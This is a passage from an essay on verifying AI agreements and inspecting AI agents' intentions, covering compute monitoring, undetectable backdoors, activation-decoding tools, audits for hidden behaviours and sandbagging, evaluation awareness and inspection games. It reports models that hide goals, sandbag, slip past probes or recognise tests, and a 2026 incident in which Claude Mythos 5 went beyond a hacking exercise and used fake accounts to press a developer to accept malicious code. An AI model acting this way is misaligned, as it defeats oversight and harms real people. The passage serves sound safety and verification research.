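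The exact wording of the shared goal matters more than the example suggests. Suppose the merged AI maximises 0.6 times the number of paperclips plus 0.4 times the number of thumbtacks, and a gram of metal makes either one paperclip or one thumbtack. Every gram is then worth more as a paperclip, so the AI never makes a thumbtack. If it maximises 0.6 log(paperclips) + 0.4 log(thumbtacks) instead, the best choice is 60% paperclips and 40% thumbtacks. The two AIs would have to bargain over such details, and their demands could be as incompatible as their demands about anything else.

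Handing over resources creates another risk. Suppose A has 60 units and B has 40, and the successor devotes 60 per cent of whatever it receives to A's goals and 40 per cent to B's.

| What the sides do | Units serving A's goals | Units serving B's goals |
|---|---|---|
| Both hand over everything | 60 | 40 |
| A hands over everything, B nothing | 36 | 64 |
| A hands over everything, B hides 10 units | 54 | 46 |

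If A goes first and B then keeps its own resources, A loses 24 units. They can reduce this risk by programming the successor to work only for A until B has contributed its share, and only for B if A fails to contribute. They could also hand over their resources in small steps. If A first hands over 6 units and B then stops, A loses only 2.4.

Neither precaution helps if B hides 10 units and says it has handed over everything. The successor would have to find the hidden resources, which is much like finding hidden copies. It would also inherit the effects of anything B already arranged in the outside world.

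Dai's comparison works best for programs that somebody writes line by line. If the successor is a neural network, A and B can watch every step of its training. They will then know exactly where it came from, which is more than A knows about B's existing agent, but they will still have to work out what goals it has learned.

Dai raised a different difficulty in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). An AI that lets people shut it down or change it apparently could not merge with one that does not. If merging is a large advantage, developers may put their AIs at a disadvantage by keeping control of them. Governments and companies are in any case unlikely to give all their assets to a shared machine. They might accept a narrower successor, such as the AI Clifton imagined, which would only carry out a treaty, but each side would then keep enough resources to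 break the treaty.

### Evidence that an AI treaty could use

Researchers who study treaties on AI mostly work on the more limited problem of how one state could check what computations another runs. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide this problem into two parts. A state has to show that it described its declared computations accurately, and that it ran no large undeclared ones. They propose six layers of evidence for activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

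| Layer | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | A record of what each chip did | Serious security problems remain, and old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fit the declared work | Could fit existing chips after more development |
| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Could fit existing chips after more development |
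| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Ready, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Simple, but staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Anything spies or intercepted messages can uncover | In use, but other states find the results hard to check |

Baker and colleagues think that a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would cover each other's weaknesses. If each layer had a 50% chance of missing a violation and they failed independently, all six would miss it only one time in 64. Real layers would be less independent, because a government that can frighten whistleblowers can also coach its staff for interviews. The layers that rely on people could provide some assurance soon, but a determined state could probably get around the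 technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

Power meters would help inspectors account for chip use. Suppose B has 10,000 chips, which supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Inspectors have accounted for 7 million, and a forbidden training run would need 1 million. The other 200,000 are too few for the run, but at that rate B could complete it in five months, so inspectors would have to keep a running total of unaccounted chip-hours.

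*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines which agreements states could verify now and which after five years of serious effort. It finds that states could already verify a joint project in which they pool resources. They could not yet verify rules about what happens inside data centres, but probably could after five years. Agreements on weapons that use AI would be harder to verify, because the weapons move around and armies keep their workings secret. These conclusions allow for some unfavourable conditions, including efficient training across many small data centres and rapid progress in algorithms.

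*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also found that most methods need years of research, but adds that physical access can often substitute for them. Inspectors could already count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to make sure none leave. Chips that report their own location would be less intrusive. Servers in known places could time each chip's reply, and a chip that replies within a millisecond can be no more than about 150 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.

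Export controls may produce some of these tools first. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what purpose. They consider only methods that the United States could introduce in about a year, and think these could also help monitor international agreements.

These methods would verify computations and how computers are used, not motives. A perfect record could prove that B trained its model with no more computing than the treaty allowed, but A would still not know what B or the model would do in a crisis. Cankaya's system comes closest to checking intentions because it would screen what approved models are used for. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to catch is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose.

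### Finding undeclared computers

Monitoring a declared data centre is of limited use if B has a secret one. Cankaya and colleagues treat this problem as outside the scope of their gateway. Large data centres are conspicuous, though. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, so analysts could look for the power supply as well as the building. But the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much, so a state might power a secret data centre without using its public grid.

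Computing is also becoming harder to detect from its electricity use. The same report estimates that the amount of computing chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, work that needs 130 megawatts today would need about 12 in five years, and the world already had around 500 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts, according to a 2023 estimate. The report therefore treats tracking the chips themselves as more reliable, since only a few factories make them. It also rates spies, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible and available within a year.

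Some people have suggested that states could hide computers under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal them, and notes that nobody has established whether underwater data centres large enough to train leading models are feasible. Many small data centres on land may be a more practical way to cheat. If they can train a model together, inspectors may have to look for sites with only a few thousand chips.

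*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects some small secret data centres to go unmonitored under an agreement. It argues that monitoring the large ones would still help, because a cheat would want to use them too. B might discover an algorithm in secret, but inspectors could stop B from applying it on its best computers. B might respond by disguising the forbidden work as something permitted.

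Hidden copies of an agent are much harder to detect than hidden training. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for months, but a copy of a finished mid-sized model may run on a handful of chips in an ordinary office. A treaty might therefore prevent B from secretly training a stronger agent but still not assure A that the inspected agent is the only one. A may do better to watch what a hidden copy would need in order to do harm, such as money, weapons or access to important networks. SALT I's negotiators made a similar choice when they limited silos because satellites could not count missiles.

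### Is AI harder to verify than nuclear weapons?

In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong argued that AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. AI research needs only skilled people and computers, rather than the rare materials and large, specialised equipment needed for a bomb. They therefore thought verification would require "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of these people and computers throughout every participating country. They also thought punishment would deter states less, because AI might begin to improve itself very quickly, and a state that reached this point in secret could become strong enough to ignore later sanctions.

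The claim about equipment now looks too pessimistic for the largest models. Training one takes a great deal of electricity and thousands of specialised chips made by a small number of companies, so inspectors have something to measure. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers it reasonable to monitor computing power for now, but not permanently. Better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same computing power, and a finished model can gain new abilities by spending more time on each answer. If those trends continue, Shulman and Armstrong's description may become accurate again.

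Daley warns that a system that detects a forbidden training run only after somebody has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He therefore wants checks during training and a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

Daley also expects the transparency–security trade-off to get worse as AI improves. A rival with good analytical tools could combine harmless-looking reports on chip use with satellite images and job advertisements to work out when a laboratory runs its experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. A state that fears this will reveal less. Its rival will then be less sure of the state's compliance and will demand more access, which makes the fear worse. Daley thinks careful design and joint tests can slow this cycle but not end it.

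Shulman and Armstrong thought states would have more to gain from an agreement on AI than from nuclear arms control, because an AI disaster could threaten every country and a single winner could dominate the rest. But Daley points out that the leading state may want to be that winner, and would then have no reason to accept monitoring. Verification can make more cooperation possible where both sides already want some, as *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests for risks that cross borders, but it cannot make states want to cooperate.

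Shulman and Armstrong saw one way around the difficulty. If early AI systems gave some states a decisive advantage, those states might use it to enforce safety rules on everyone else. The other countries would then depend on the intentions of the dominant states, which they could not make submit to inspection.

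## Finding an AI system's intentions in its weights

Even if B hands over its agent's genuine weights and lets A study and run them for as long as A likes, A may be unable to tell what the agent will do in a crisis.

A very small network shows why. It bargains over a prize and takes in two numbers: x is the share on offer, and y is its rival's current weakness on a scale from 0 to 1. It accepts an offer if

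max(0, x − 0.5) − 3 × max(0, y − 0.9)

is above zero. (Here max(0, z) keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into 0, a step that many neural networks use.) Unless the rival is very weak, the second part is 0 and the agent accepts anything above 0.5. If y reaches 1, the second part is 0.3 and the agent refuses every offer up to 0.8. An inspector who tries only rivals of ordinary strength will find that the agent always accepts 0.6. Anyone who reads the formula will see the exception at once.

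A large language model does similar arithmetic with billions of weights, and nothing in the file marks which of them deal with a rival's weakness. Training adjusts the weights together, so a habit may depend on millions of weights that each contribute to many other habits. As the model runs, it turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations, which hold its intermediate results. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* says that the company cannot easily decode activations, and that trained researchers had to interpret the results of even its better tools.

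### What would count as an intention

An inspector could look for an agent's intentions in several places.

| Where to look | How to look | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The goal the agent states | Ask it | Training may have taught it to give a false answer |
| Its activations while it decides | Decode them | The decoding may be wrong, and it covers only the situation at hand |
| Its choices across many situations | Run a copy | The inspector may miss the situation that matters, or the agent may recognise the test |

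If an intention is what an agent would choose, including in circumstances that have not yet arisen, then it is a pattern in the agent's choices. The agent's statements and activations are evidence about that pattern, but they need not contain a description of it. For example, the small network above exploits weak rivals, but no part of the formula represents exploiting them as a goal.

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". The AI's motives have to be good enough to stop it from going rogue even in these situations. For A, the equivalent is a situation in which B's agent could break their agreement and get away with it. The agent's choices in these situations matter most to A, but they are also the hardest to learn about, because A can't safely create a real one to see what happens. A has to simulate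 them or infer what the agent would do from safer cases.

### What no general checker can do

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what any automatic inspector could achieve. It concerns properties of what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

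No checker can always tell whether a program will ever attack. Suppose one could. Take any calculation, which may finish or may run for ever, and write a program that does the calculation and then attacks. This program attacks exactly when the calculation finishes, so the checker could also be used to tell whether the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every calculation.

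The theorem is about a checker that must give a correct answer for every possible program. It leaves open whether A can check the one program B has submitted. A program whose only instruction is to cooperate, for example, is trivial to check. A checker may also answer "don't know", and A can refuse to deal with any program that gets this answer, though A will then turn away some honest programs. FairBot works in much this way, because it defects whenever it fails to find a proof.

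A neural network also falls outside the theorem, for a different reason. It takes a fixed number of steps to produce each token, so that calculation always finishes, and in principle A could try every input up to a given length. The difficulty is mostly the number of possible inputs. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10 to the power of 500 messages that are 100 tokens long.

B could also make its agent easy to check, for example by putting the network inside a short program that blocks any payment above $1,000. A could then prove that the agent never pays more than this through that program, without understanding the network. This works for limits that a short program can enforce, such as caps on payments or lists of permitted actions, but not for a promise to bargain honestly, because nobody knows how to write a short rule that recognises every kind of dishonesty.

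### Backdoors that inspectors cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden response to a secret signal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests the model and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it tell any applicant how to change the last digits of the requested amount so that the model approves the loan.

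Goldwasser and colleagues prove two results under standard cryptographic assumptions. The more general one applies when an inspector can query a model but not look inside it. A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) so that nobody without a secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

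The other result applies only to certain simple models, including a type of network with a single hidden layer. For these, no efficient algorithm can tell a model with a backdoor from a clean one, even if the inspector has the weights and the training data.

Nobody has shown that the second result holds for large language models, so A might still find a backdoor by examining the weights of B's agent. The first result is more worrying for arrangements that keep the weights secret. Zero-knowledge proofs would let A question B's model and verify that the answers came from the committed weights, but A, like the bank, could not rule out a backdoor, however many questions the model answered correctly.

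Cruder backdoors are easier to find. Goldwasser and colleagues think that a backdoor planted by tampering with the training data will probably fail their test for undetectability, because existing statistical methods can detect traces of the tampering.

Goldwasser and colleagues also consider how to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. The two sides could verify every step of training and generate its random numbers jointly. This would suit a successor that A and B build together, but it would not protect A if B also chose the training method. The finished model could also be trained a little more, but they show that some backdoors survive this. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt the secret signal, as long as the defender knows roughly how large the signal is and the attacker hasn't planned for the noise. B would have to accept any of these changes to its own agent, and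 might suspect A of using them to weaken it.

### Turning activations into words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for describing a language model's activations in readable text. The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions come to contain more of what was in the activation, without anyone having to supply correct descriptions.

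In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". The description of its activations at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme in advance. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations. They added the difference between the two to the model's own activations, which changed the rhyme about half the time. The description therefore captured something the model used, though not completely or reliably.

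The method has also helped explain real faults. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

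But the descriptions also contain false details. If a text mentions a dynasty, for example, the description may name a king who does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. That is good enough for a developer looking for ideas to test, but much less satisfactory for a rival deciding whether to end a treaty, who may need the details to tell whether a system is preparing for a betrayal by others or planning its own.

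The descriptions are also incomplete. The reconstructions account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations, and nobody can say in advance that a hidden plan would not be in the rest. An agent might also learn to evade this kind of tool. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of nearly 200 researchers and officials, lists probes that a model learns to slip past among the weaknesses of current methods. (A probe is a simple detector that looks for a particular pattern in activations.)

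Two leading teams have moved away from trying to fully understand neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team had shifted to more immediate problems by December 2025. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. One reason he gave was that the company increasingly needs to catch and explain misbehaviour in its current models. A treaty could not count on a complete explanation soon, though neither change shows that one is impossible.

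### Searching for planted secrets

Researchers can measure how well inspectors do by giving a model a secret and asking people who haven't been told the secret to find it. In one such experiment in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and then trained it to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the aim.

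That result is encouraging, but the game tested only one model with one secret, and nobody can repeat it with people who already know the answer. *AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, and gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. Another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally.

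Some of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and others from fictional documents that described it. All were then trained not to confess, some more strongly than others. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the auditor could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
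| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus summaries of 50 earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus many answers whose opening words a helper model had written | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus many messages that the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

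The three best methods put the model in unusual situations where its training not to confess works less well, and none of them looks inside the model. Tools that examine or alter activations helped with some of the easier models, but on models trained more strongly against confessing, they were on average slightly worse than conversation alone. Altering activations to encourage honesty did the most harm, partly because the models then often admitted to faults they didn't have.

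Looking inside the model sometimes gave the auditor a useful lead. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Using conversation alone, the auditor exposed one such model in 1 of 16 attempts. With a tool that breaks activations into recognisable topics, it succeeded in 8, because the tool pointed it towards government and regulation. But two of the methods that only vary the model's input succeeded in 15.

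The auditor often had the evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the expected test answers. The tool that finds topics picked up features of programming competitions, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles. Better auditors might make more use of such evidence, since Haiku 4.5 was a small model, well behind the best of late 2026. However, a stronger target might also be better at hiding.

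On the hardest models, which were trained on example conversations and then given the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent. Suppose A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B's agent has a secret of this kind, and that the auditor never accuses an innocent agent. A clean audit would lower A's suspicion only to about 8 per cent. These models may be easier to audit than real ones, because short, narrow training tends to leave clear traces. *AuditBench* contains no innocent models, so it can't be used to measure how often an auditor would falsely accuse one.

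More recently, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested AI auditors on the model that Marks and colleagues built. Auditors given the tool that describes activations in words found the root of the model's misbehaviour more often than auditors without it. Unlike the auditors in earlier work, they could succeed without seeing the data that had caused the misbehaviour. This matters for mutual inspection because B may be willing to show its weights but not its training data.

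### An audit that accused the innocent

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a game that did include innocent models, and the auditors lost. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the game, which was about sandbagging, where a model conceals what it can do. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests although they could have done well, and three had harmless oddities but did as well as they could. The auditors, a second team, had to tell them apart.

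The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and accusing all three innocent models because harmless oddities looked suspicious. A probe for deception correctly flagged one sandbagger, but it also raised false alarms, so the auditors had trouble telling when to trust it.

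They then had 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each.

With so few models and a single team of auditors, the game can't give a reliable error rate. The institute also made the auditors' task harder by letting the other team train models specifically to fool them. Taylor and colleagues say that this represents a malicious developer and that secrets which arise by accident may be easier to find. But a rival inspecting B's agent would naturally worry about a developer who wants to deceive. The false accusations would matter as well, because an AI auditor that mistook oddity for guilt, as American leaders did with Iraq, could destroy an agreement that both sides were keeping.

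One result was more useful to inspectors. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance on that test. Some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so the method didn't reliably identify the ones that were. But A may not need to know whether B's agent was sandbagging to measure how strong it is, since A can train a copy this way and test it again. The method may work less well on a model that conceals its abilities for reasons of its own, and it doesn't show how the agent plans to use those abilities.

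### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises when someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only because it recognises the test will pass, and may behave differently afterwards. Weapons inspectors did not have this problem, because a missile in a silo does not change when a satellite passes over.

Inspectors can count how often a model writes that it suspects a test, but unstated suspicion is harder to measure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their descriptions of activations to find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to believe it was in a test but did not say so. Nobody can observe the model's beliefs directly, so the researchers checked whether the measurements changed as they should. Signs of suspicion were more common in tests than in real use, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. This is good evidence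 that the method detects something real, but it does not show how often the suspicion changes what a model does.

An incident in 2026 shows how hard that is to establish. The AI Security Institute gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left the models' internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

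Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models recognised the test. If a government institute and the developer can't settle that question, a rival with less access is unlikely to. More realistic tests would help. A model with access to the real internet may see fewer signs that it is in a test, but it can also do real damage. The institute no longer allows such access as standard in its hacking tests.

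Suppose B's agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test but otherwise betrays A at every opportunity. It would need to be very good at recognising tests to avoid exposing itself. If it recognises 90 per cent of them, its chance of getting through 20 without a mistake is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12 per cent. If it recognises 99 per cent, the chance is about 82 per cent. These figures assume that it recognises or misses each test independently. If all 20 share the same telltale sign, it may pass them all.

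Simulated crises are especially likely to contain such signs. A wants to know what B's agent would do if A were nearly defenceless, but the agent may know that this has never happened. The programs that DiGiovanni and Clifton designed avoid this problem because they receive no information about whether they are in a simulation. It may be much harder to keep such information from a language model trained on a wide range of text about the world.

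### What developers know about their own models

Developers have more access to their models than any rival is likely to get, but even they are cautious about what they can prove. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour the company did not intend, is very unlikely to be affecting a model's behaviour generally without the company's knowledge.

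The conclusion draws on four arguments from Anthropic, based on its experience with earlier models, what it has learned from training processes that it designed adversarially, how it trained the current models, and its tests of those models. Each argument alone supports only a judgment of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". A rival that received only the weights could reproduce the tests but not the other arguments. To use those, it would need B's training records, which might help it build a better agent of its own, so the transparency–security trade-off applies here too.

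The document makes a more limited claim about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, like the small network's refusal to settle with a very weak rival, arguing only that the expected harm is low. It also lists as limitations that such misalignment may be harder to find than the company expects, and that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

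METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the document in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

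As in Cold War arms control, this reassurance depends on what the other side cannot do, so it weakens as capabilities grow. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, similarly describes most current language models as fairly well aligned but expresses great concern about future ones.

Good behaviour in one setting may also be a poor guide to behaviour in another. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. So if B's agent keeps small trade agreements, A can't assume it will also keep a treaty in a crisis, even if B sincerely trained it to do both.

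A model's written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey cites this as a reason to develop tools that examine activations directly.

A rival also has more reason to suspect that an agent was deliberately misaligned. Anthropic can treat deliberate misalignment as a separate risk, which it judges to be low. A company can investigate its own staff and computers, but A has no such control over B, which may have strong reasons to train its agent to deceive. A may also lack the computing power to test the agent as B would use it. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* mentions tests that use only a fraction of the computing power available to models in real use,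 and an agent with longer to think may find options that never came up in the test.

### Better readers and more readable agents

Optimists could still argue that future AI systems will be better at inspection than people or current models. Haiku 4.5 could already investigate a model without human help, and the tool that describes activations in words shows that a language model can learn to interpret another copy of itself. No proof so far rules out much more capable inspectors, although even they may be unable to find backdoors.

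*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that advanced systems might also understand intelligence well enough to redesign themselves in a simpler form that is easier to interpret. They would have a reason to do so if others would then trust them with valuable agreements. According to the essay, early systems are likely to be poor at making believable commitments, even if they surpass people in other ways, but their redesigned successors are likely to be much better.

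One argument for this, from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, is that many different models can often perform the same task equally well, so there is a good chance that some are easy to understand. According to the essay, this probably does not extend to systems with very general abilities, especially if they must compete with rivals built for speed rather than clarity.

Another approach is to build an agent out of smaller parts that inspectors can examine one at a time and understand more easily than the whole. But an agent can use a trustworthy part for a bad purpose. For example, a module that predicts how many soldiers each side would lose in a war could help an agent avoid the war or choose when to start it. To know which it was for, A would have to understand how the rest of the agent uses the predictions.

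Even if A understands exactly why B's agent accepted an offer last month, it may not know how the agent will respond to one next month. The essay suggests that this gap between explanation and prediction will matter most when one agent is much more capable than the other or is trying to deceive it. Similarity may make agents easier to judge. People's shared evolutionary history makes them fairly good at judging one another, whereas AI systems from different developers could differ much more. If A cannot judge B's agent, it might rely on a third agent that shares many parts with A's own and has a long history with B's. But A would then depend on that agent's honesty as well as its judgment.

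Clifton warns that AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other's inner workings or design successors that others can read. During that period, they might be little better than people at proving their intentions. Even systems that could build a more readable successor might decide not to if the work took so long that a less careful rival would gain a decisive lead.

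The evidence from 2026 fits this order better than the reverse. Mythos 5 could take harmful actions against real people and organisations during a hacking exercise, while an AI auditor usually failed to find the best-hidden secrets in *AuditBench*. Neither result shows what the strongest systems could do in a real conflict or inspection. Developers and governments can still affect the order, for example by working more on inspection or agreeing to delay agents whose intentions nobody can yet read.

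## How much inspection is enough when it can be deceived

An auditor that misses most secrets may still deter cheating. If the audited party expects to lose more from the audits that catch it than it gains from those that don't, it has no reason to cheat. Game theorists have worked on this problem since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of arms control inspections, as Avenhaus recounts in *Applications of Inspection Games* (2004).

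### How often inspectors must succeed

In an inspection game, A checks whether B is keeping to a rule that B may gain by breaking. Compared with complying, B gains g from a violation that A misses and loses L from one that A finds. If A inspects with probability p, and an inspection finds a violation with probability d, A catches a violation with probability p × d. Cheating doesn't pay if

p × d ≥ g/(g + L).

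Suppose g is 1 and L is 4, so that A has to catch at least one violation in five.

| Share of violations that an inspection finds | How often A must inspect |
|---|---|
| All | 20% of the time |
| Half | 40% of the time |
| A quarter | 80% of the time |
| A fifth | Every time |
| Less than a fifth | No rate is enough |

The auditor in *AuditBench* succeeded only 22.2 per cent of the time on the hardest models. With these values of g and L, A could still deter B with an auditor that succeeds that rarely, but A would have to use it nine times in ten.

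A bigger penalty makes A's task easier. If L were 19, A would have to catch only one violation in 20. But when inspectors make mistakes, they also penalize the innocent. Suppose L is 4 again, and inspections catch a quarter of violations but also accuse an innocent B one time in ten, who then loses 3. If A inspects every time, an honest B loses 0.3 on average. A cheating B gains 1 three times in four and loses 4 the rest of the time, an average loss of only 0.25, so B does better by cheating. An audit like the AI Security Institute's, which at first accused every innocent model, would give B even more reason to cheat.

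A must also be willing to keep inspecting. If inspections cost A something and B always complies, A will be tempted to stop, and then B will cheat. Avenhaus illustrates this with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. The model predicts that inspectors will check one passenger in 20, a rate determined by the €3 fare and the €60 fine. It also predicts that one passenger in 60 will travel without a ticket, a rate determined by the fine and the €1 cost of each check.

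In 1966 Michael Maschler studied an inspector who can commit to a random schedule. In such models, the inspected side obeys the rule while any inspections remain (von Stengel 2014, *Recursive Inspection Games*). An AI inspector might be able to make this commitment by publishing its code, like the players in a program game, as long as it kept its random draws secret.

The timing of A's visits matters because B may be able to count them and know when none are left. In Melvin Dresher's 1962 model, A has a fixed number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods, and B sees each visit. If A has one visit for two periods, and B gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 from a failed one, A should visit in the first period with a probability of one third. A often does better to wait, because B can cheat safely once the visit has been used. Even so, B gains a third of a unit on average.

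Dresher assumed that an inspection always finds a violation in progress. According to *Multi-agent interaction and nonlinear Markov games* (2019), researchers partly abandoned that assumption in the 1980s, when they applied inspection games to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a single value for d can mislead, because B may be able to choose the violation that A's inspectors are worst at finding. Repeating the inspection doesn't help if it misses the same things every time.

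### Paying to simulate an agent

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies an inspection that always works but costs money. One player can pay to run a copy of the other and see what it will do.

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and is thinking of letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI is honest, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble share equally. But Bobble may have told it to take the whole $150,000. If Alice has no way to check, she keeps her money in the bank. Now suppose she can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sealed environment that the AI can't tell apart from actually managing her money.

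In the better equilibrium, Alice simulates the AI, Bobble, five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking. Bobble gets $25,000 if it is honest. If it plans to steal, it gets $150,000 one time in six, which is also $25,000 on average. Bobble plans to steal 7 per cent of the time. At that rate, simulating saves Alice an average of $7,000 (7 per cent of $100,000), which is what it costs her. On average, she ends up $16,250 better off than if she had kept her money in the bank.

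If the price of a simulation fell to $1,000, Alice would still simulate five times in six, but Bobble would plan to steal only 1 per cent of the time. As with the Munich tickets, cheaper inspection reduces cheating without making inspection more frequent. If the price rose above $20,000, Alice would do better to keep her money in the bank. There is also a worse equilibrium at any price above zero, in which Alice expects theft and keeps her money in the bank without simulating.

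A real AI might sometimes recognise the simulation, so suppose that Alice simulates every time and each simulation exposes a dishonest AI with probability d. Planning a theft then earns Bobble $150,000 × (1 − d) on average, which is more than the $25,000 it earns by being honest unless d is at least five sixths. This is the inspection game again, with a gain of $125,000 from undetected theft and a loss of $25,000 if Alice finds out. If Bobble also had to pay a fine of $475,000 whenever a simulation exposed it, Alice would need to catch only one planned theft in five to deter it.

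Kovařík and colleagues prove that letting one player simulate the other can make both better off if simulation takes few enough resources and mistrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. In other games, simulation can leave both worse off. Suppose two people are considering starting a business, and one of them would protect his share of the profits with a password. If the other can simulate him, she can learn the password and steal the money. He expects this and refuses to go ahead. The superpowers faced a similar problem when inspections revealed military secrets.

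Simulating an opponent can even harm the player who does it. If one driver in a game of Chicken always simulates the other, the second driver can safely commit to driving straight, because the first will foresee this and swerve.

### Knowing only how alike two agents are

Two agents may be able to cooperate with much less information. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) considers agents that see a single number measuring how differently the two make the decision at hand.

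In the simplest example, A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other 3. Each player gives its agent a threshold. The agent sees the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, and cooperates if the total is no higher than its own threshold. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate and each player gets 2.

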